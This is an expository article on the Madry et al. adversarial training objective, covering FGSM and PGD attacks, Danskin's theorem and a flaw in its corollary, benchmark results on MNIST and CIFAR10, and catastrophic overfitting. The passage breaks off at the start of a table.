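# The Madry et al. adversarial training objective and its use on text, code and other discrete inputs

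## Adversarial examples and training for the worst case

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a model to do well on unmodified examples. Adversarial training first looks for the change to each example that would most increase the model's error, among the changes an attacker could make, and then adjusts the model to do well on the changed example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated this as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause. They worked with images, where a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Words and program instructions cannot be changed by such small amounts, so the same objective needs additional techniques on text and code.

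### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a picture or the verdict of a film review. A neural network classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights and written $\theta$, to compute a probability for each label. It predicts the label with the highest probability.

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 yields about 2.3. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over $n$ training examples small:

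$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

The average loss includes only the training examples, so the network can fail on an input that is very close to one of them, but not in the training set, without raising the average.

To lower the loss, training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$. This gradient has one number per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with fresh examples. The same calculation, backpropagation, also gives the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter and the weights stayed fixed. Ordinary training doesn't use this second gradient, but an attacker can use it to nudge each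 pixel in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the network worse on that picture without changing the network.

### What an attacker may change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make a network misclassify them. They took a picture, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled some of their altered pictures "ostrich", though the pictures look unaltered to a person. The search succeeded for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

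Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues also used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

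Robustness depends on what the attacker may do, so any claim about it must specify a perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of an input that the attacker is allowed to submit. For images, the usual set is a norm ball, meaning every image within a fixed distance, or radius, of the original. For example, an MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Under the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. With a radius of 0.1, a pixel at 0.50 may move anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60, and all 784 pixels may change by up to 0.1 at once. Under the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. With the same radius, the attacker can change one pixel by 0.1 or all 784 by about 0.0036 each.

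Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the max norm by how computers store images. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier should not respond to such differences. On MNIST they allowed a much larger radius, 0.25, arguing that each pixel there roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. Every perturbation set needs a similar justification, because training gives all its members the original's label. The definition doesn't require a distance, however. For a sentence, the set could contain every version that replaces one word with a synonym.

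Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute $\nabla_x L$. A black-box attacker lacks them, and can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. Madry and colleagues compared attacks of both kinds on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of their adversarially trained networks had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures. A seven-step gradient attack computed on the network itself cut this to 50.0%. The same attack left accuracy at 64.2% when they computed it on an independently trained copy, and at 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training, so the last result alone would have made the network look almost immune.

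### How a sentence becomes numbers

Text must be converted into numbers before it reaches the network, whereas an image is already a grid of numbers. The designer fixes a vocabulary, a numbered list of tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. Program code is converted the same way, with tokens such as a bracket or part of a variable name.

Suppose the vocabulary has six entries: 1 "the", 2 "film", 3 "was", 4 "dull", 5 "slow", 6 "superb". The numbers are only names. "Slow" is number 5, but this does not place it halfway between "dull" and "superb". To avoid suggesting any such order, one writes each token as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the list. The network also holds a table with one row of real numbers for each token. That row is the token's embedding, and training adjusts it along with the other weights. Multiplying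 the one-hot vector by the table picks out the matching row, though in practice software simply fetches the row, hence the name "embedding lookup". With invented embeddings of three numbers each, "the film was dull" enters the network like this:

| Token | Number | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.0, 0.3) |
| film | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) |
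| was | 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.0, 0.1, 0.2) |
| dull | 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.2, −0.7, 0.1) |

Everything after the last column is arithmetic on those twelve numbers. The word "dull" affects the prediction only through 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1. If "slow" replaces "dull", the network uses the row for "slow" instead, perhaps (0.3, −0.5, 0.0), and the rest of the calculation runs as before. Many networks also add a vector for each position in the sentence, but that vector doesn't depend on which word is there. The lookup is therefore the only step that turns words into numbers the network can add and multiply.

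Backpropagation can compute a gradient for the 0.2 in the last row, and an attacker with access to the network's internals can change that value to 0.21. But the table has no row (0.21, −0.7, 0.1), so the attacker has no word to type. Burst (2019) notes in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of these methods for language, that training on perturbed embeddings can make a model more robust but produces no adversarial sentence.

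### From Wald's minimax rule to the 2017 objective

Planning for the worst case is much older than neural networks. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions under uncertainty around it. In one example from *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), an inspector must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after checking a small sample. The risk of each inspection rule depends on the share of defective units, which is unknown. If the inspector knows how probable each share is, the natural choice is the rule with the lowest average risk. When such probabilities do not exist or are unknown, Wald thought it reasonable to use the minimax rule, which has the lowest worst-case risk. He showed that the problem can be read as a two-person game in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

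Security fits this description well, because nobody knows how probable each future attack is. Adversarial training uses both of Wald's rules. It averages the loss over the training examples, as ordinary training does, and takes the worst case only over the attacker's changes to each one.

Engineers and mathematicians developed the worst-case approach further under the name of robust optimisation. Mądry and colleagues refer readers to a 2009 book on it by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) explain in *Understanding Adversarial Training* that the approach is motivated by errors in measured data, since a solution that is optimal for the recorded data can become poor or even impossible when the data shift slightly. One therefore defines an "uncertainty set" of possible data and picks the solution that does best under the least favourable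 member.

Sometimes the worst case has a formula. Suppose one wants coefficients $x$ that bring $Ax$ close to $b$, but the data table $A$ may be off by any error $\Delta$ whose size (the square root of its summed squared entries) is at most $\gamma$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|(A+\Delta)x - b\|_2 \;\le\; \|Ax-b\|_2 + \gamma\|x\|_2,$$

and some allowed $\Delta$ reaches the bound. Minimising the worst case is then the same as minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on large coefficients. Shaham and colleagues cite this equivalence as one of several links between robustness and regularisation, the practice of restraining a model so that it does better on new data. The maximum disappears from the problem because the model is linear. With a deep network it stays, and somebody has to search for it.

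The first people to train networks on adversarial examples wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard penalty on its weights and about 1.3% with dropout, another common regulariser. They saw the gain only when they also generated adversarial changes to the outputs of the network's inner layers. Generating each example required a separate, computationally intensive optimisation, which made wider use impractical.

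Goodfellow and colleagues removed most of that computation with a method based on their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the total rises by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit and by about 150 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 inputs, although no input changes by more than 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, using the signs of $\nabla_x L$ in place of the signs of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient and one step.

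They then trained a network on an equal mixture of the loss on clean digits and the loss on digits altered in this way. A network of the same kind misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples without this training and 17.9% with it. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same maximum size, which left the error between 86% and 90%. The benefit therefore came from choosing the harmful direction rather than from adding noise. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the results don't show how the network would have done against an attacker who took more steps.

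Two groups formulated the procedure as a min-max problem in November 2015. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) criticised earlier training methods as heuristics with no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers are robust. Its objective minimises the sum, over training examples, of the largest loss that any change within a norm ball can cause. Shaham and colleagues arrived at the same form from robust optimisation, with a general uncertainty set around each example. Both groups approximated the inner maximisation. Shaham and colleagues called an exact solution intractable in general and a full search at every update impractical, so they took one step on the input to increase the loss, then one step on the weights to reduce it. They expected this to double the training time. Huang and colleagues computed the attack on a linear approximation of the network.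 In a variant, they let the attacker alter the output of the lower layers instead of the raw input, much as later researchers did with word embeddings.

The objective was about two years old when Mądry and colleagues took it up, and they credit both papers. They claimed two new contributions, a stronger attack inside the training loop and evidence that this attack comes close to solving the inner problem. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. To test how well it works, they ran it on a few MNIST and CIFAR10 images from 100,000 random starting points per image. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in that set, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. If almost every starting point leads to about the same loss, a single run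 is good enough for training.

They also criticised the earlier evaluations. Shaham and colleagues had tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy with a radius of 0.7. That result reflected the weakness of the attack because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, leaving no digit to recognise.

The evidence for PGD has limits, some of which Mądry and colleagues state. Restarts cannot rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that gradient steps rarely reach. They conjecture that no attacker relying on gradients will do significantly better than PGD, and they support this with experiments but do not prove it. Those experiments use images inside max-norm balls, where every intermediate point on the way to the worst example is also an image.

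## Setting up and solving the objective for continuous inputs

### Reading the objective term by term

Mądry and colleagues state the goal of adversarial training in one line:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The objective is easiest to read from the inside out. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make, and the perturbation set of $x$ contains every resulting input $x+\delta$. For a max-norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every $\delta$ whose entries all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation finds the change with the highest loss for one example, with the weights fixed. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these highest losses over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution from which examples come. That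 distribution is unknown, so training uses the average over the training examples. The outer minimisation searches for weights that make this average small.

The order of the minimum, average and maximum determines what the attacker can do. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different change for each input. The maximum is also inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses after seeing the weights.

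If the highest loss in an input's perturbation set is small enough, no allowed attack can change the prediction for that input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. With cross-entropy, a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ is small enough, because the correct label then has more than half of the probability. This guarantee requires the true maximum. An attack algorithm only finds some allowed change, and the loss there can be lower than the maximum, so a low loss under one attack does not prove robustness.

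The loss is also a substitute for whether the answer is right, which is what users care about. The classification error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy replaces it in both the inner and the outer problem. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, and Cevher explains the objection in lecture slides of the same title. Cross-entropy (suitably scaled) is an upper bound on the error, so weights that lower the bound also lower the error, but an attacker who raises the bound does not necessarily raise the error.

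An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a change that would make the network misclassify an input. Suppose a network has to label a picture of a cat as cat, dog or horse. One allowed change gives these labels probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the cross-entropy is 0.92 and the network still predicts "cat". Another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so the cross-entropy is only 0.80, but the network predicts "dog". The attacker picks the first change and fails. Robey and colleagues instead let the attacker maximise the lead of the highest-scoring wrong label over the correct one, while the weights still minimise cross-entropy. The two sides then optimise different quantities, so the game is non-zero-sum. With only two labels, maximising cross-entropy does not have this problem, because the loss exceeds 0.693 exactly when the prediction is wrong.

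### Approximating the worst change

FGSM approximates the inner maximisation with one gradient and one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}$ replaces each entry of the gradient by $+1$, $-1$ or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full radius. This is the best possible move if the loss is linear across the whole ball. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a pixel that should go up at the start may have to come down later. PGD therefore takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient at each point:

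$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the perturbation set by the nearest point inside it. For a max-norm ball this means clipping: a pixel that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ goes back to exactly $\varepsilon$ from its original value. For a Euclidean ball, one shrinks the whole change until its length is $\varepsilon$. The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. (The formula in the 2017 paper has $x$ inside the gradient where $x^t$ belongs. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the gradient at the current point.)

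Training then goes as follows:

1. Choose the perturbation set, for example a max-norm ball of radius 0.3.
2. Take a small batch of training examples and pick a random starting point in the perturbation set of each one.
3. Take a fixed number of gradient steps on each input, with the weights unchanged, and project after every step. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, clip them to that range too.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the resulting inputs, average it over the batch of $N$ examples, and take one step against it with learning rate $\eta$:

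$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i^*, y_i)$$

5. Discard the altered inputs and continue with the next batch. They were bad for the old weights, and the new weights have other weak points.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR10 they used a radius of 8 and seven steps of 2, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. With these settings, a single run from a random starting point may not be able to reach the whole allowed set. On MNIST, for example, 40 steps can move a pixel by 0.4, which is enough to go from the centre of its interval to either end but not to cross the full width of 0.6. Random starting points help because each image gets a new one whenever training returns to it, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several attacks per update.

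Adversarial training is slow because a seven-step attack needs seven extra gradients, taken with respect to the input, before each weight update. Goodwin and colleagues trained a 50-layer network for 150 passes through CIFAR10 on two graphics processors. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, while training with seven PGD steps and input changes bounded in the Euclidean norm took 9.1 hours. On a set of larger photographs, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours.

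### One update by hand

A linear classifier with two inputs and weights $w = (2, -1)$ is simple enough to work through by hand. The label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the margin $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

For example, the input $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ with label $+1$ has margin $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ and loss 0.371. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

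The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $(-0.620, 0.310)$, so the loss rises when the first coordinate falls and when the second rises. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and gives $\delta = (-0.1, +0.1)$. The altered input is $(0.4, 0.3)$, its margin is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.474. No allowed change gives a higher loss, because each coordinate has moved as far as allowed in the direction that raises it.

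PGD reaches the same point in four steps. With steps of 0.04 and a random start at $\delta = (0.03, -0.06)$, it moves to $(-0.01, -0.02)$, then $(-0.05, 0.02)$, then $(-0.09, 0.06)$. The fourth step leads to $(-0.13, 0.10)$, where the first entry is outside the allowed range, so projection returns it to $-0.10$. More steps don't help here because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere for a linear classifier.

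The next step is to update the weights. At the altered input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $(-0.151, -0.113)$. A step of size 1 against it gives new weights of about $(2.151, -0.887)$. The worst-case margin rises from 0.5 to 0.594, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.474 to 0.439. An ordinary update of the same step size, with the gradient taken at the unaltered input, would have lowered the worst-case loss to 0.444. The difference after one update is small and comes mostly from the second weight, which the adversarial update shrinks more in magnitude. Smaller weights limit how much this attacker can raise the loss.

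### Why training can differentiate at the worst input

The weight update in step 4 treats the altered input as ordinary data, even though the worst change depends on the weights. The update therefore appears to omit a term in the gradient of the worst-case loss that accounts for how the attacker's change shifts when the weights move.

A theorem that J. M. Danskin published in the 1960s shows that no such term is needed. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one example and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} g(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst case. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{S}$ is compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded, and that the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and is continuous. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the weights move in a direction $h$ is

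$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ is the set of all worst changes for the current weights. If there is only one worst change $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, and it is the gradient of the loss with $\delta^*$ held fixed: $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$.

The attacker's response adds nothing to the gradient because $\delta^*$ already maximizes the loss. A small change in the weights may shift the best $\delta$ slightly, but near a maximum a slight shift barely changes the loss. In the example above, the best $\delta$ is at a corner of the allowed square and does not shift at all. The worst-case loss in that example has a formula, $\ln(1+e^{-(w\cdot x - 0.1|w_1| - 0.1|w_2|)})$, and differentiating it at $w = (2,-1)$ gives $(-0.151, -0.113)$, the same gradient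 as before.

The theorem does not require a norm or small steps in $\delta$. A finite set of changes is compact too, so the weight update also applies to lists of word substitutions, but PGD does not.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because they commonly contain ReLU units. These units output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, so they have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, which training should never hit in practice.

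A bigger difficulty is that PGD finds only approximate maximisers. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires at least one exact maximiser. It warns that a suboptimal point can give a zero gradient, which stops training. Suppose the loss is $d\theta$, the attacker may choose $d = 0$ or $d = 1$, and $\theta = 1$. The exact maximiser is $d = 1$, with loss 1 and gradient 1. A weak attack that returns $d = 0$ gives a gradient of 0, so $\theta$ does not change, although lowering it would reduce the worst-case loss.

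Mądry and colleagues answer this by restricting the attacker. If PGD stops at a local maximum, that point is the true maximum of some smaller set $\mathcal{S}'$ around it, so the theorem applies to $\mathcal{S}'$ and the update makes progress against an attacker confined to $\mathcal{S}'$. This claim is much weaker than the original, because the rest of $\mathcal{S}$ is unprotected and $\mathcal{S}'$ can differ at every update. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, and relies on adversarial training working well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

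### A gap in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary that would apply if PGD found an exact maximiser every time. If $\bar\delta$ is any worst change and the gradient $h = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ is not zero, then $-h$ is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. This holds even if there are other worst changes besides $\bar\delta$.

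The proof applies Danskin's formula to the direction $+h$. One of the terms in the maximum is $h \cdot h$, so $\phi'(\theta; h) \ge \|h\|^2 > 0$, and the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. The proof then concludes that the worst-case loss falls along the negative gradient. This follows if the function has an ordinary gradient, since reversing the direction reverses the sign of the slope, but it does not follow at a kink, where a function can rise in both directions.

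The simplest counterexample has one weight $w$ and the loss $d \cdot w$, where the attacker chooses $d = -1$ or $d = +1$. The worst-case loss is $|w|$. At $w = 0$ both choices give a loss of 0, so both are maximisers. Suppose the attack returns $d = +1$. The gradient there is $+1$, so by the corollary, decreasing $w$ should reduce the worst-case loss. But at $w = -0.1$ the attacker switches to $d = -1$, and the worst-case loss rises to 0.1. It would rise for any other step size too.

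Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues identified this error in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Cevher, a co-author of the paper, uses nearly the same counterexample in his slides, where $d$ can be any value from $-1$ to $1$.

The problem also occurs where some direction would lower the worst-case loss, unlike at $w = 0$, which is already the best weight. Take two weights $a$ and $b$, both 0, and two allowed changes with losses $a + 2b$ and $a - b$. The losses are tied at 0, and their gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. If the attack returns the first change, a step of size $\eta$ against its gradient leads to $a = -\eta$, $b = -2\eta$. The first loss falls to $-5\eta$, but the second rises to $\eta$, which becomes the new worst-case loss. Lowering $a$ alone would have reduced both losses.

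Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which takes several worst changes into account at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the calculation. DDi computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for each of $M$ adversarial examples, finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length, and steps in the opposite direction. In the example, one third of $(1,2)$ plus two thirds of $(1,-1)$ is $(1,0)$, so DDi lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The shortest average $v$ satisfies $v \cdot h_i \ge \|v\|^2$ for every gradient $h_i$, so if $v$ is not zero, a small step along $-v$ lowers all the tied losses. This guarantee covers only the $M$ examples used, and a real perturbation set may have infinitely many maximisers.

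Following a single gradient is less risky if the loss is convex in the weights. For that case, both *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) state a form of the theorem in which the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches the function at the current point and never rises above it. A single step along a negative subgradient can increase a convex function, but a long series of steps of suitably shrinking size still approaches the minimum if one exists. This result does not apply to deep networks, because their losses are not convex in the weights.

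How much the gap matters in training depends on how often ties occur. Exact ties with conflicting gradients are rare among all possible weights, because the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere. However, training tends to move towards them, since lowering the highest of several losses brings it level with the next. Near ties are enough to cause trouble at realistic step sizes. If we add 0.01 to the first loss in the two-weight example, the input change that produces it becomes the only maximiser and the theorem applies. A step against its gradient then lowers the worst-case loss only if $\eta$ is below 0.01. A larger step raises the second loss above the previous worst case.

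The corollary is false as stated, but nobody has shown that the error does much harm to the networks people actually train. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR10, so the usual update does reduce the loss that PGD finds. On CIFAR10, Latorre and colleagues found that in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales values using averages over the batch), DDi made training more stable and raised robustness faster early on. With ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are common in practice, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain this.

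Even with correct gradients, training may not converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied training as a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns, each playing its best response to the other's last move. They proved that this process may never converge, even with a linear classifier on simple artificial data, although the game has a unique equilibrium in which the classifier is robust. The proof does not directly cover the procedure described above, which makes a small weight update at each step instead of a full best response. In their experiments, adversarial training also failed to converge.

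### Many peaks of nearly the same height

The strongest evidence that near ties are common comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted PGD 100,000 times per image to defend the method. The runs ended far apart but at nearly equal losses, and their perturbations were at angles of about 90° to each other. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The perturbation set therefore seems to contain many separate loss peaks of similar height. Cevher shows a similar pattern and concludes that the best perturbation is typically not unique.

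In this landscape, one run of PGD finds a loss close to the highest that any run finds, so training gets a strong example with a reasonable amount of computation. But the update follows the gradient at only one peak, which makes the corollary harder to apply. In practice, training may make up for this over time, because PGD starts from a new random point on the next visit to the same image and may end at a different peak.

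Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture about gradient attackers, which they call first-order adversaries, on the same experiment. If no such attacker does significantly better than PGD, a network that resists PGD should resist all of them. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against attackers with limited computing time. They consider the class broad enough to be useful because most optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods.

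To test the claim, they trained an MNIST network and invited outsiders to attack it in the *MNIST challenge* (2017). They published its weights in October 2017 and accepted attacks until May 2022. The accuracy of the network under some of these attacks was:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nov 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | Nov 2017 | 92.52% |
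| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | Nov 2017 | 89.62% |
| Square Attack (random search without gradients) | Jan 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack (best entry) | Aug 2021 | 88.00% |

Nearly four years of attempts brought accuracy only 1.62 percentage points below its level under PGD with restarts. In the parallel *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), PGD with ten restarts cut accuracy to 45.21%, and the best attack listed by August 2018 cut it to 44.71%. The conjecture has held up well for these networks, if "significantly" allows for a difference of one or two percentage points.

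The table also shows that going from one start to 50 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, so a single run of PGD can miss successful attacks on some images even if the losses on a few sample images are tightly clustered. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so falls outside the class of attackers that the conjecture describes, did better than PGD with 50 restarts. A network that resists gradient attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks. Both networks in the table went through PGD training, so the results aren't evidence about networks with a different defence, whose gradients may be much less informative.

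### Accuracy, network size and a trick for handwritten digits

With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% when FGSM perturbed them at radius 0.3. After PGD training, its accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits, 93.2% under the 40-step attack used in training, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

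CIFAR10 was much harder. They trained a residual network, a standard design for photographs, in its original size and in a version with layers ten times as wide:

| CIFAR10 network | Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original width | Ordinary | 92.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Original width | PGD | 79.4% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | Ordinary | 95.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
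| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

After PGD training, a network that had been almost defenceless against PGD attacks classified nearly half of the attacked images correctly. Training on FGSM examples at the same radius left accuracy under PGD at 0.0%. PGD training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by 7.9 points in the wide network and 13.3 in the narrow one. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness on CIFAR10 "still far from satisfactory". Later networks have improved on it considerably. CodeSOTA's tracker page *Adversarial Robustness* lists 71.1% as the top result at the same radius, for a 2023 network under a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack.

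Mądry and colleagues conclude that robustness needs larger networks than ordinary accuracy does, and they give a geometric reason. A simple boundary may separate two groups of points but still cut through the balls around some of them. A robust classifier has to keep each ball entirely on one side, which can require a much more complicated boundary. They tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small network, whose first two layers had two and four filters, and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits by ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. The worst-case loss fell as the networks grew.

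The CIFAR10 table supports a narrower version of that conclusion. Making the network ten times wider added 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images but only 2.1 points under the 20-step attack. At this scale, the extra capacity mostly helped recover accuracy on unaltered images, which robust training had reduced.

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and part of its robustness comes from thresholding the input pixels. After PGD training, only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single nonzero weight. A filter normally combines a patch of neighbouring pixels, but each of these three computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel $x$ separately. The output is zero for pixels below a threshold and rises linearly above it.

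With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the filter outputs 0 for a black pixel at 0, and still outputs 0 if an attacker with radius 0.3 raises the pixel to 0.3. The filter erases all changes to pixels that start below $\beta - \varepsilon = 0.1$, which include most of the background in MNIST images. The attacker can switch the filter on by raising a grey pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, but the filter's gradient is zero at 0.2, so a gradient attack that starts there receives no gradient through that filter. This may be one reason why random restarts and gradient-free searches found successful attacks that single runs of PGD had missed.

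Thresholding is a sensible defence for digits, where a pixel is either ink or background. Colour photographs have no such division, which may explain part of the gap between 89.3% and 45.8%. The filters alone were also not enough. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image.

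## How training on continuous inputs goes wrong and how to notice

During adversarial training, the loss on altered inputs can fall because the network has become harder to fool or because the attack has become worse at finding the changes that fool it. The training loss looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the network with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

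### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Madry et al. trained a wide CIFAR10 network on FGSM examples. It classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly but had no resistance to PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 90.3%, so FGSM made the images easier to classify, which is a warning sign in itself. Madry et al. explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, and the network can overfit to them.

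FGSM can miss a successful attack within its radius. Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.05 raises the loss from 0.2 to 1.2, but brightening it by 0.10 lowers the loss to 0.1. Because the loss rises at first, FGSM with a radius of 0.10 brightens the pixel by the full 0.10 and ends at a loss of 0.1. Training on that example corrects almost nothing, even though brightening the pixel by 0.05 would fool the model. PGD with smaller steps gets close to the peak loss, so it gives training an example worth correcting.

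Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to a sudden drop in PGD accuracy to 0% during training, even on the training images. They trained a residual network on CIFAR10 with one-step attacks and a radius of 8/255, then tested it with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

| Starting point of the one-step attack | Step size | Unaltered images | PGD |
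|---|---|---|---|
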